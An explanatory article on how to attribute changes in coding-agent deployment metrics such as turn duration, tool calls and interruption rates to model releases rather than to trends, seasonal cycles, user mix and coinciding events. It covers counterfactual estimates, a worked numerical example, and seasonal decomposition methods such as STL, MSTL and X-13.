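# Attributing changes in AI agent deployment data to model releases, seasons and coinciding events

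## What deployment metrics record and why a change in them has several causes

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads a request, runs a command or edits a file, reads the result, and continues until it has an answer or a person stops it. Most published data on how people use agents cover two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The companies log each piece of work and use the logs to compute deployment metrics, which measure a system in real use rather than in laboratory tests. Typical metrics are how long an agent runs before it stops, how many actions it takes, and how often its user steps in.

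Attribution is the problem of explaining why a deployment metric changed. One obvious possible cause is a model release, the date on which a developer makes a new model publicly available, and there has nearly always been a recent one. In spring 2026, the makers of the code editor Zed counted ten variants of OpenAI's GPT-5 in active use among their customers. Holidays, price changes and product launches happen around the same time as releases and can also change the metric.

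OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) charts the agent computing that the median researcher at the company uses per day, valued at the prices outside customers pay. The value stayed around 150 to 165 dollars into July 2026, then climbed to roughly 600 by late August. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) guessed that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. He may well be right, in which case the date that matters is the exposure date, when a given user's traffic begins to run on the new model, rather than the later public release. The chart alone isn't enough to confirm his guess, though. The dollar value rises when people switch to a model with a higher price per token, even if they ask for no more work than before. OpenAI also put its training systems under new security restrictions in late July and August, which may have changed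 how researchers spent their days.

### What the main metrics count

Turn duration is the metric people most often read as a measure of autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines it as the time from when Claude starts working to when it stops, whether because it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Anthropic calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Turns get shorter when the model is faster or uses subagents, which are extra agents that work on parts of a job in parallel. They get longer when users make more ambitious requests. Speed can also vary within a single model. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times faster than the regular version.

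Other firms use the same phrase for a different quantity. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by the software analytics company Jellyfish, a turn is a stretch of agent activity between two human inputs, and its length includes idle gaps. One agent in that data ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish. Jellyfish credits Claude Opus 4.7 with longer runs than its predecessor, but its chart of the longest 0.1% of turns is less clear. Opus 4.6 held steady at around 70 to 100 minutes, while Opus 4.7 started lower, rose above 150 during early adoption and settled near 90, within the Opus 4.6 range. A model that can run for longer would produce the spike, but so would early adopters who saved their biggest jobs for it.

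Tool calls are the individual actions an agent takes, such as running a command or reading a file. Tool calls per user is the week's total divided by the number of people active that week, so an influx of light new users lowers the figure even if nobody changes their habits. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged 43 developers' use of Claude Code and Codex, where a single request can include several runs of the model. The average request led to 10.8 tool calls, the median request to only 2, and one request in a hundred to 113 or more, so the average depends heavily on a few very long jobs.

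The number of tool calls also depends on the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and default settings. Zhu and colleagues' totals work out to about 1.01 tool calls per step for Claude Code and 1.34 for Codex, so a developer who switches products may show a jump in tool calls for much the same work. *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected from open-source developers, groups nearly two million tool calls into categories, partly because each harness has its own name for the command-line tool. A tool call is also weak evidence that an agent is working independently. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex from inside OpenAI, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that 21.9% of turns in ordinary ChatGPT used at least one external tool, against 60.3% in Codex, so some tool calls come from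 simple conversations.

Approval and interruption rates measure how people supervise agents. According to Anthropic, new users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Some of the change is probably due to the default setting, which asks for approval every time, because people take a while to find out how to change it.

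Interruptions don't have a fixed meaning either. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. In *SWE-chat*, the action for leaving planning mode makes up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before a hard interruption. It seems many people stop the agent when they see its plan. A harness without a planning mode would have a different interruption rate with the same model and users. Jellyfish Research can't distinguish an interruption from a user adding information, and a message typed while the agent is still working may not appear in the logs as a new request.

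Counts of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, are easy to miscompare, even though they look objective. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, adds the tokens a model reads to the tokens it writes. Johnston and colleagues count only those it writes. The two counts are very different for coding agents, because an agent rereads its whole history at every step. In the data of Zhu and colleagues, about 95% of all tokens were stored history that the model was reading again. A release with a larger memory could therefore raise the combined count even if agents did no extra work. The method of averaging also affects the result. Among engineers at OpenAI's business customers, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's output tokens but 88.3% of the output tokens of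 all engineers combined, because the engineers who use Codex use it heavily.

Task mix is the share of use that goes to each kind of work, or to work of each difficulty. Companies have a model sort conversations because there are too many for people to read. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person, and found that the share of sampled individual users who sent at least one request worth eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Some of that increase could come from people sending more requests, even if the mix stayed the same. If one request in a hundred is that large, someone who sends 10 requests a month has about a 10% chance of sending at least one large request, and someone who sends 30 has a 26% chance.

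None of these metrics measures the quality of the work. Zed acknowledges this about its own figures, noting that a shorter session might produce better code.

### Two questions on one chart

When tool calls per user go up, people may be using the agent differently, or the agent itself may be acting differently. The metric is a product of two things:

tool calls per user = requests per user × tool calls per request

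Total calls can rise from 100 to 110 because requests increase from 20 to 22 at 5 calls each, or because calls per request increase from 5 to 5.5 across 20 requests. A chart of the total looks the same in both cases. The difference may not matter to a company planning its computing capacity, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a new model takes more actions on its own initiative.

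Splitting the product doesn't fully separate the causes, because calls per request also rise when people hand over harder jobs. Anthropic describes autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". Johnston and colleagues attribute the growing difficulty of requests to both better models and users' growing experience, and their data don't separate the two effects. An agent's behavior can also change without a new model. In March 2026 the slowest tenth of turns on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Zed went from at least 294 seconds to at least 425 in three weeks, a rise of 44% under an unchanged model name. Zed's staff could not tell whether the cause was server load, the handling of longer contexts or something else. If a release had fallen in those weeks, people would very likely have attributed the slowdown to it.

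### The counterfactual

To say that a release raised a metric by some amount is to compare the metric with the value it would have had without the release. That value is the counterfactual. Nobody ever observes it, because the release did happen, so every attribution rests on an estimate of it:

estimated effect = observed value − estimated counterfactual

Any error in the estimated counterfactual causes an equal and opposite error in the estimated effect. If the estimate of the counterfactual is 5 too low, the estimate of the effect is 5 too high, and more data of the same kind won't correct the error.

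The simplest estimate takes the old value as the counterfactual. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a typical pair of figures: OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human intervention in October, against 23% in March. As a description this is useful. As a measure of what new models did, it assumes that nothing else would have changed between March and October, and OpenAI itself had found researchers handing over a different mix of tasks over the course of the year. What a before-and-after comparison really contains is a sum:

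observed change = effect of the release + trend + season + other events + change in users + change in measurement + noise

Trend is movement that was already under way, and it can be very steep. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* fitted growth rates to the researchers' usage that Willison examined. If a series doubles every month, each month is 100% above the last, so a release in the middle would seem to have doubled usage even if it had no effect.

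Seasonal changes repeat with the calendar, but they don't always go in the direction you'd expect. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, recalls that he and many others spent the December holidays tinkering with the new tools. Use of an agent that people run only at the office would have fallen in the same weeks.

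A confounder is another cause of change that occurs at the same time as the release. The growth chart in Johnston and colleagues has a single mark for both the launch of a Codex app for Mac computers and the opening of Codex to OpenAI's free and cheapest plans. Sometimes the other cause builds up slowly. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments as they adopted Codex, but that its computing power had also grown a lot.

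The mix of users behind an average also changes. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* puts the growth in individual Codex users who are not developers at 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. The way usage is measured changes as well. For example, OpenRouter's labels for types of task only begin in mid-2025. The irregular movement left over is noise, which limits how small an effect anyone can detect.

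Adding up the effects of separate causes is a simplification, because a better model and a lower price, for example, may strengthen each other's effects. In that case, no single number measures the effect of either one.

### A constructed example

This example uses invented numbers so that the true answer is known. Over twelve weeks, a coding agent's weekly tool calls per user have a baseline of 100 + t, where t is the week number. At the start of week 9, the developer releases a new model, which adds 10, and cuts the price, which adds 5. A holiday in weeks 11 and 12 subtracts 15. The users and the counting method stay the same, and there is no noise.

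| Week | Trend | New model | Price cut | Holiday | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 109 | +10 | +5 | 0 | 124 |
| 10 | 110 | +10 | +5 | 0 | 125 |
| 11 | 111 | +10 | +5 | −15 | 111 |
| 12 | 112 | +10 | +5 | −15 | 112 |

Weeks 1 to 8 are the pre-period, the data from before the event, and their values run from 101 to 108 with an average of 104.5. Weeks 9 to 12 average 118. The plain before-and-after estimate is 118 − 104.5 = 13.5. This is the sum of 6 from the trend, 15 from the model and the price cut together, and −7.5 from the holiday, which lowers the value by 15 in two of the four weeks.

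The estimate of 13.5 is close to the model's true effect of 10 only because its three errors, 6, 5 and −7.5, happen to partly cancel, leaving 3.5. An analyst who stopped the data at the end of week 10 would get 20, and one who used only weeks 11 and 12 would get 7. The correct counterfactual keeps the trend, the price cut and the holiday and removes only the model. This gives 114, 115, 101 and 102, which average 108, so the model's effect is 118 − 108 = 10.

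Real data come with no table of causes to check against, but an analyst can check the method with a placebo test, which runs the same analysis on a date or a group where no effect should exist. If we suppose that the release came at the start of week 5, the before-and-after method compares an average of 102.5 for weeks 1 to 4 with 106.5 for weeks 5 to 8 and finds an effect of 4, although no release took place then. This false effect is a sign of the trend but not of the price cut, because no price changed in week 5. Even a placebo test that found no effect would not separate the effect of the price cut from that of the release.

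### Where a counterfactual can come from

One family of methods forecasts the metric from its own past. Here the line through weeks 1 to 8 continues to 109, 110, 111 and 112, an average of 110.5, and the estimated effect falls to 7.5. This corrects for the trend but not for the holiday. Someone with several earlier years of data could work out that the holiday lowers the metric by 15 in each week it affects. Adjusting for that brings the estimate to 15, which is the right figure for the combined effect of the model and the price cut. The metric's own past cannot separate those two effects, because they began on the same day.

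A second approach uses a comparison series, such as the users of a similar agent with the same trend and the same holiday but no new model. Subtracting the change in that series removes the holiday's effect, even without data from earlier holidays. Whether the result is 15 or 10 depends on whether the comparison users also got the price cut. If some of them leave for the new model, the release has changed the comparison series too, so the series no longer shows what would have happened without the release.

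The developer can also create the comparison by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the old model while everyone gets the lower price and the same holiday. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the group on the old model would record 114, 115, 101 and 102, and the gap between them and everyone else would be 10 every week. Outsiders can't run this comparison because only the company that operates the agent decides which model each user gets.

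## How the use of AI follows the calendar

To remove the season from a deployment metric, an analyst needs to know how large the seasonal effect is. The calendar changes both how much people use an AI system and what they ask it to do. Changes in volume affect totals such as tokens per day, while changes in the mix of requests affect averages such as turn duration, even when total use is flat. Most published data cover only one of these changes, and people often treat it as evidence about the other.

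### The week and the day

The volume of AI use can vary greatly within a week. Ansible Lightspeed, a coding assistant for people who automate computer systems, received an average of 1,065 requests on Tuesdays and 241 on Saturdays between April 2023 and May 2024, according to *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024). A comparison of the three days before a Friday release with the three days starting that Friday would show a steep fall in use, whatever the new model was like. Comparing whole weeks avoids this problem.

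A weekend dip in AI use can come from students as well as office workers, so it doesn't show who the users are. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) found that the study assistant Syntea is busiest on Tuesdays and quietest on Sundays.

Volume per person also changes within the day. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined traffic to a service that hosts downloadable models for other people's programs. Requests were lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. and peaked between 3 and 4 p.m. The number of active users rose again between 9 and 11 p.m. without a matching rise in requests, so requests per user fell.

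Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index, a recurring study of what people do with Claude, found that about 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. The figures cover the chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. These shares don't show whether total use fell at weekends, or by how much. Suppose people have 100 conversations on a weekday, 35 of them personal. The weekend share would reach 50% if personal conversations stayed at 35 and all others dropped from 65 to 35, which would cut total use by 30%. It would also reach 50% if total use stayed at 100 and 15 conversations switched from work to personal matters.

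Claude Code has a similar weekly pattern, with less personal use overall. At weekends, backend architecture, API debugging and data storage lose the most share, while AI agent design, quantitative trading and games gain the most. Hobby projects probably need a different number of tool calls from office work, and people may supervise them less closely. If so, average turn duration could rise and fall every week with no change in the model. Anthropic's report doesn't break turn duration down by day, so the size of this effect is unknown.

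The number of conversations and the mix of work in them can also push a metric in opposite directions. The work people do with Claude at night and on weekends leans toward highly paid occupations, and conversations about highly paid work use more tokens. Tokens per work conversation could therefore rise on a Saturday while total tokens fall.

The mix of users also changes at weekends. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) measured how often US users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, accepted its suggestions. The rate was relatively high at weekends, at 23.5%, but people who normally coded only during the week accepted fewer suggestions when they coded at a weekend. The weekend average was higher partly because a different group of people was coding. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in the mix of users or tasks.

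Some calendar effects last only a few days. On 14 April 2026, tax requests to Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on 15 April, the US filing deadline, and dropped sharply the next day. For any model released on 16 April, a chart of tax requests would show that drop on release day.

### The school year

Visits to ChatGPT's website fell 9.7% worldwide in June 2023, according to an estimate by the web analytics firm Similarweb reported in *ChatGPT suddenly 'isn't booming anymore,' Google A.I. researcher says* (Pastis, 2023). The researcher, François Chollet, blamed the summer vacation. He also argued that seasonal dips appear only in mature products, because growth hides them in young ones. The use of coding agents is growing very fast, so growth could hide seasonal dips there too. If use doubles in a month and a holiday takes away 20%, the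 chart still shows a rise of 60%.

Similarweb's age data only partly support the student explanation. In Similarweb's *ChatGPT Starts to Bounce Back in US as School Year Resumes*, US traffic falls by 10% in May, 15% in June and 4% in July, while the share of users aged 18 to 24 falls from nearly 30% to less than 27%. For every 100 visits in April, about 30 came from that age group. By July, the total was down to about 73, with about 20 from that group. So people aged 18 to 24 accounted for roughly 10 of the 27 lost visits, and visits from people over 24 fell by nearly a quarter. This assumes that both groups visit equally often, and Similarweb doesn't track children. Still, something other than college vacations seems to have reduced traffic too. One candidate is ChatGPT's mobile app, which came out in the same months and took some people off the website.

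Students use AI less during holidays. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the complete chat histories of 36 undergraduates at one US university, a total of 10,536 messages. Use fell over spring break, the summer of 2023 and the December holidays. Because the sample included only students, the study can't show what share of ChatGPT's users are students.

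How closely students' use of AI follows the calendar also depends on the product. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) reports that questions to course chatbots peaked before exams and fell during the fall break. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), four optional course tools received, on average, nearly half of their use in a single peak week. A less restricted chatbot in the same study had no significant spikes during the semester.

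In August 2025, Futurism used data from OpenRouter to argue that ChatGPT depends heavily on students. In that data, OpenAI's models processed an average of 79.6 billion tokens a day in May, with a peak of 97.4 billion on 27 May, and 36.7 billion a day in June. *ChatGPT use is picking up again* (Giles, 2025) reported that use stayed low throughout July and then recovered. In September, TechRadar's *ChatGPT registers huge surge in traffic as schools (and classes) resume* reported 78.3 billion tokens for 18 September.

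The figures come from OpenRouter, which handles requests that developers' programs send to models, so they don't include students who type questions into the ChatGPT app. This makes the timing less persuasive than it looks. OpenRouter also handles only a small share of OpenAI's business. Aubakirova and colleagues put OpenAI's entire API, the channel through which programs call its models, at about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, roughly a hundred times OpenRouter's May figure.

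In a sample that small, one customer's project can move the total. Willison's (2025) *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter* describes a much smaller case in which one person seemed to be generating most of the traffic from his tool to the model Qwen3 14B. There is some evidence that a single model also caused the spike in May. besthub.dev's *What 2025's AI API Market Data Reveals* reports a spike in GPT-4o mini that month and suggests that OpenAI's marketing may have been responsible. Forum readers of OpenRouter's chart also identified GPT-4o mini, and noticed an earlier burst in March. If they are right, student use does not easily explain the March burst, which ended while most schools were still teaching.

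Futurism gives only totals for May and June. Daily counts for each model would show whether GPT-4o mini accounts for the fall, but might not identify the cause, since a homework app could run on GPT-4o mini. OpenRouter also records which tool sent the tokens, if the tool identifies itself. Counts by tool could distinguish a homework app from a company processing a large batch of documents.

The September figure is even weaker evidence. It compares one day with a monthly average, and 18.7 billion of the 78.3 billion tokens went to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August. Excluding GPT-5 leaves 59.6 billion, but some of its users would presumably have used an older model if it hadn't been released. The return to school and the release of GPT-5 came within weeks of each other, so we can't tell from the total how much each contributed.

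The share of coursework in Claude conversations provides better evidence. Anthropic (2026) found in its March report, *Learning curves*, that coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, and attributed some of the fall to school breaks. PPC Land, citing that report, gives a fall of 12 percentage points in countries where students were on break and 5 points where classes were running. If the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, the break lowered it by 7 points in the countries on break, and about 5 points of their fall would have happened anyway.

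New users probably explain much of those 5 points. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl advertising campaign during the same period, and many casual users signed up. Coursework's share can fall even if students ask as many questions as before. If 19 of 100 conversations are coursework and 58 new conversations about other things are added, the share drops from 19% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.6 also came out during the February sample, so a simple comparison of the two months could have attributed to the model a change that came mostly from school breaks and advertising.

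*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen et al., 2025) ranks the topics of 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, a general chatbot separate from GitHub's coding assistant. Science and language learning fell in the rankings in the summer of 2025, while entertainment rose. Programming was much less common in September than in January. The researchers attribute this to existing users finding new uses and new users being less technical, but nine months of data are too few to show whether the decline was seasonal or lasting. The data also can't show changes in volume, because the researchers sampled about 144,000 conversations a day regardless of total use.

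### The winter holidays

The winter holidays of 2025 are the hardest season to check, because none of the main published samples shows how daily volume changed between Christmas and the first working week of January. Anthropic's samples come from November 2025 and from 5 to 12 February 2026. Microsoft's run from 7 January to September 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues published their study of OpenRouter on 4 December 2025. Anthropic now samples conversations continuously, hour by hour, so it should be able to measure the holidays of 2026.

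Until then, the evidence is indirect. The 36 students used ChatGPT less around the December holidays, while Willison and other enthusiasts spent theirs trying out coding agents. Judging from the weekend data, Claude Code use would probably shift toward hobby projects when offices close. Anthropic has suggested that people returning from such projects to office work is one possible reason Claude Code turns got shorter in early 2026. This is plausible, but a two-day weekend may be a poor guide to a two-week holiday, when people can start much larger projects.

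### Whether models follow the calendar too

In December 2023, people began to suspect that seasonal changes could come from the model as well as from its users. ChatGPT users complained that it had become lazy, and OpenAI replied that any change was unintentional. Some users proposed the "winter break hypothesis", which holds that the model's hidden instructions include today's date and that it may have learned from human writing that people do less work in December.

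One developer tested whether the date affects the length of answers by telling the model that it was May in some requests and December in others. The December answers were 5% shorter, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*. When the AI researcher Ian Arawjo repeated the test, the difference he found was not statistically significant.

The test's main weakness is that it compares only two dates, and running it more times wouldn't fix that. Any two dates might produce different answers for reasons that have nothing to do with winter. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same questions, changing only the date in the instructions to cover every day of 2024. On math problems, the gap between a model's best and worst date averaged 7.75 percentage points and reached 14. These gaps compare the extremes of a year, so they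 overstate the difference between two typical days.

The scores showed no consistent seasonal pattern. The correlation between the date and a model's accuracy had a median of 0.02 across 27 combinations of model and test, where 0 means no trend over the year. A slump confined to late December would barely affect that number, but the researchers also checked whether the same dates raised or lowered different models' scores. A date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. This is good evidence against a winter slump in accuracy that many models share. It doesn't rule out shorter answers, because the researchers didn't measure length.

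*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six models with dates between 2024 and 2026 and found that changing the date switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong. Overall accuracy moved by only about 2 points, because most of the switches canceled out. The length of a given answer changed by an average of 5% to 27%, depending on the model, but some answers got longer and others shorter, so this doesn't imply a change in average length. The month mattered for one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, whose output shifted five times as much on January dates as on its median date. For two other models, the year mattered most. A harness that gives an agent the date therefore probably adds some day-to-day noise to its metrics, but no seasonal pattern that an analyst could predict in advance.

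Performance can also vary with the time of day. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. Daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation in its average score. The researchers suggest that companies may save computing power when their servers are busy, which could lower the quality of answers, but they didn't observe the servers. They also tested only one problem and one model, and the cycles they found don't match a 24-hour rhythm exactly.

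Results from daily tests of newer models also vary. In *GardenBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August 2026 but lost to it on the same tasks on 23 and 26 August. A before-and-after comparison using one day for each model could have favored either one.

### One December of data

Estimating a yearly pattern takes at least two years of comparable data, and few agent products have that. Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI launched its current Codex that spring. Their logs contain dozens of weekends, enough to measure a weekly pattern well and track how it changes, but only one complete Christmas.

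Christmas 2025 came a month after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose a metric rose by 10% between November and January. The holiday might have had no effect and the model might have raised use by 10%, or the holiday might have cut use by 10% and the model might have raised it by about 22%. Seasonal decomposition, which splits a series into trend, season and remainder, can't separate these two cases with data from only one December. Data from a second December will help only if the company still measures the same thing for a similar group of users, and Anthropic has already replaced the week-long samples it used in earlier Economic Index reports. An analyst could borrow a holiday pattern from an older product such as ChatGPT, but a pattern shaped by students who stop working in December would poorly predict use by programmers who spend the time off trying a new agent.

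## Seasonal decomposition and how it fails

Seasonal decomposition is the standard way to remove calendar effects from a metric. It splits each value Y of a series into a trend T, a seasonal component S that repeats with the calendar, and a remainder R. Removing S gives the seasonally adjusted series. The decomposition has no separate component for model releases, so a release's effect is absorbed into one or more of these three components, and seasonal adjustment removes any part absorbed into S.

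### Adding or multiplying

The components can combine in two ways:

additive: Y = T + S + R

multiplicative: Y = T × S × R

An additive seasonal pattern lowers every Saturday by a fixed number, and a multiplicative one lowers it by a fixed percentage. Ansible Lightspeed's users sent 1,065 requests on an average Tuesday and 241 on an average Saturday. If Tuesday use grew tenfold to 10,650, the additive pattern would predict 824 fewer requests on Saturday, or 9,826. The multiplicative pattern would predict about 23% of Tuesday's requests, or 2,410, which is far more plausible if the new users resemble the old ones.

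Cleveland, Dunn and Terpenning noted that seasonal swings often grow as the trend rises, and suggested transforming the data before decomposing them. Taking logarithms turns the multiplicative form into an additive one, log Y = log T + log S + log R, so a program that fits only additive models can handle both forms. A difference in logs corresponds to a ratio, so a rise from 100 to 110 is the same size as a rise from 1,000 to 1,100. Logs don't work for a metric that is sometimes zero, such as the number of interruptions on a quiet day.

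### STL step by step

Robert Cleveland and colleagues published STL, short for seasonal-trend decomposition using loess, in 1990. Loess draws a smooth curve through data by fitting a small regression around each point, in which nearby observations count for more than distant ones. For daily tool calls with a weekly pattern, STL starts from a trend of zero and goes through six steps, which *Correlation recurrent units* (2022) lists as follows:

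1. Subtract the current trend from the data.
2. Put all the Mondays in one sub-series, all the Tuesdays in another, and so on, and smooth each one with loess. Together they form a provisional season.
3. Run moving averages and another loess over the provisional season, to find any slow drift that belongs in the trend.
4. Subtract the drift. The result is the seasonal component.
5. Subtract the seasonal component from the original data.
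6. Smooth what remains with loess. This is the new trend, and the procedure returns to step 1.

An optional outer loop reduces the influence of outliers. *Improving Accuracy Without Losing Interpretability* (2022) gives the usual weight for each observation:

weight = (1 − u²)² if u is below 1, and 0 otherwise, where u = |R| ÷ (6 × median of |R|)

If the typical remainder is 2, a day with a remainder of 6 has u = 0.5 and keeps a weight of 0.56. A day with a remainder of 15 has u = 1.25 and drops out of the next round of smoothing.

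The most important setting is the seasonal window, which determines how many neighboring weeks (or years) each sub-series uses for smoothing. It has no default in the statistics language R, so the user must choose it, according to R Documentation's *Seasonal Decomposition of Time Series by Loess*. The "periodic" option replaces smoothing with a plain average, so every Monday gets the same seasonal value. A short window lets the pattern change over time, but also lets one strange week alter it. The outlier weighting is off by default.

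### What the other methods add

Agent use has daily, weekly and yearly cycles, but STL handles only one at a time. *MSTL* (Bandara, Hyndman and Bergmeir, 2021) extends it by running STL once for each cycle, from the shortest to the longest, and subtracting each estimated cycle before the next run. The order matters because a yearly pattern in daily data has 365 separate positions, enough to absorb part of the weekly pattern.

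MSTL has been tested on simulated series with known components. On three years of daily data with a slowly changing weekly pattern, its error for that pattern was roughly half that of the alternatives. It did much worse on the yearly pattern. When the seasons were fixed and the noise was strongest, its error was 0.36 of the yearly pattern's standard deviation, compared with 0.09 for Prophet. If three years of simulated data leave that much error, a coding agent's logs are unlikely to yield a precise yearly pattern.

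Prophet is a forecasting tool from Facebook that fits a trend, smooth seasonal curves and the effects of listed holidays together. Its advantage disappeared on simulated hourly data covering three weeks, where its error for the weekly pattern was above 0.6 and MSTL's was between 0.14 and 0.37. Which method is better seems to depend on the data, so it's worth running two and checking whether they give similar estimates of the release's effect.

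Government statisticians mostly use X-13ARIMA-SEATS. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) says it first fits a regression to estimate outliers and other special effects, together with a model that predicts each value from earlier ones. The program then extracts the seasonal pattern, using either general-purpose moving averages or averages derived from the model. X-13 adds a way to model known events explicitly.

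Analysts can also write the season directly into a regression. For weekly data with a yearly cycle:

Y = a + b·t + Σ [α_k sin(2πkt/52.18) + β_k cos(2πkt/52.18)] + γ·H + error

Here t is the week number, 52.18 is the number of weeks in a year, and H is 1 in a holiday week and 0 otherwise. The sine and cosine pairs are Fourier terms, the first making one wave a year, the second two, and so on. Three pairs describe the yearly curve with six coefficients, whereas a separate value for each week would need 51. Smooth waves can't reproduce a sudden two-week drop at Christmas, so the holiday needs its own term, γ.

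### Less than two years of data

One December of data isn't enough to separate a yearly season from a one-off event, and programs handle this differently. The R Project's code for STL stops with an error unless the series is longer than two full cycles, so 104 weeks are too few for a yearly pattern and 105 are enough. MSTL runs anyway and leaves out any cycle longer than half the series. Claude Code had about 22 months of daily history in December 2026. MSTL would return a weekly pattern for it but no yearly one, and the effect of Christmas 2025 would be left in the trend and the remainder. Someone who saw only the label "seasonally adjusted" could easily assume that the holiday effect had been removed.

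Passing the 105-week mark meets the program's minimum but doesn't make the estimate good. Wright (2013), in *Unseasonal Seasonals?*, fitted a simple seasonal model to more than 20 years of US employment data. For the latest months, the standard error of the seasonal part of the monthly change was still around 70,000 jobs.

An analyst with a short history can more honestly remove only the weekly cycle, which can be estimated from a few months of data, treat the holiday as an event of unknown size, and report a range. The metric in the earlier example rose 10% between November and January. If the holiday effect was anywhere from −10% to +5%, the combined effect of everything else, including the release, was between about +5% and +22%.

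### A release next to a holiday

A different problem appears once there are two years of data. In the constructed example, the baseline is 100 + t, the new model and the price cut together add 15 from week 9, and a holiday subtracts 15 in weeks 11 and 12, so this year's holiday weeks fall exactly on the old trend line. Suppose the same holiday a year earlier, with no release, left those weeks 15 below trend. The analyst uses the "periodic" setting, which averages the two years for each week, and the estimated trend stays on the old line.

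| Distance from trend | Weeks 9–10 | Weeks 11–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 0 | −15 |
| This year | +15 | 0 |
| Estimated season (the average) | +7.5 | −7.5 |
| This year after adjustment | +7.5 | +7.5 |
| Last year after adjustment | −7.5 | −7.5 |

The decomposition recovers only half of the true +15 and assigns the other half to the season, which now has a false peak in two ordinary weeks and a holiday dip half as deep as it should be. Last year's adjusted data therefore show a slump of 7.5 that did not happen. If the analyst keeps this season next year, when the trend has caught up with the new level, the adjusted data will again fall 7.5 below trend in the same four weeks, an artifact economists call an echo.

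Outlier weighting doesn't help here because the remainders, +7.5 and −7.5, are the same size and so get the same weight. Nothing in the data marks this year as the unusual one. With a third year like the first, the median of −15, −15 and 0 would give the correct holiday effect, while the mean would still be off by 5. With only two years, the analyst has to estimate the holiday effect from the year without a release. The season is then −15 in the holiday weeks and 0 in the others, and the full +15 remains.

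### The 2008 crash and the pandemic

The same leak is well documented in official statistics. In the United States, the worst job losses of the 2008 crash came between November 2008 and March 2009. Filters like X-12, the predecessor of X-13, estimate a normal January by averaging Januaries from nearby years. In a common version, a third of the weight goes to the year in question, two ninths to each adjacent year and one ninth to each year beyond those. At the end of a series, where no later years exist yet, the latest year's weight rises to 11/27, or 41%. The filters therefore treated part of the crash as normal winter job losses.

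Wright measured the distortion by replacing the real employment figures for July 2008 to May 2009 in all 152 industry series with invented ones, chosen so that adjusted employment fell steadily by about 550,000 jobs a month. He then adjusted the series again and compared the totals. The crash had raised adjusted employment in the first half of later years and lowered it in the second half, by slightly more than 100,000 jobs at its worst in 2009 and 2010. The effect was small by 2013. Treating all of 2008 and 2009 as missing data gave a similar answer. Earlier work by Kropf and Hudson had found no material distortion, but they modeled the recession as gradual ramps that ran, on average, from October 2007 to May 2010. Wright objects that ramps this long don't isolate the few months in which the losses were concentrated. I find his objection convincing because his two quite different methods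 agree.

He also added 1% to employment in January, February and March 2007 and reran the adjustment. The adjusted series rose by only about 0.8%, and the following January it fell by about 0.15%. The distortion faded over roughly three years, and it also appeared in the years before the shock. Adding an artificial step to a deployment metric and rerunning the adjustment would similarly show how much of a real step it would remove.

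The pandemic was a far larger shock, with US employment falling by 19.7 million in April 2020 before seasonal adjustment. BLS manually marked many observations as outliers in X-13, which keeps them in the published series but leaves them out of the estimate of the seasonal pattern. *Reasonable Seasonals?* (2021), a post by David Lucca and Wright on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that BLS did this for industries with about 90% of employment that April. Lucca and Wright still expected an echo of the shock to overstate job growth by roughly 90,000 a month in March and April 2021.

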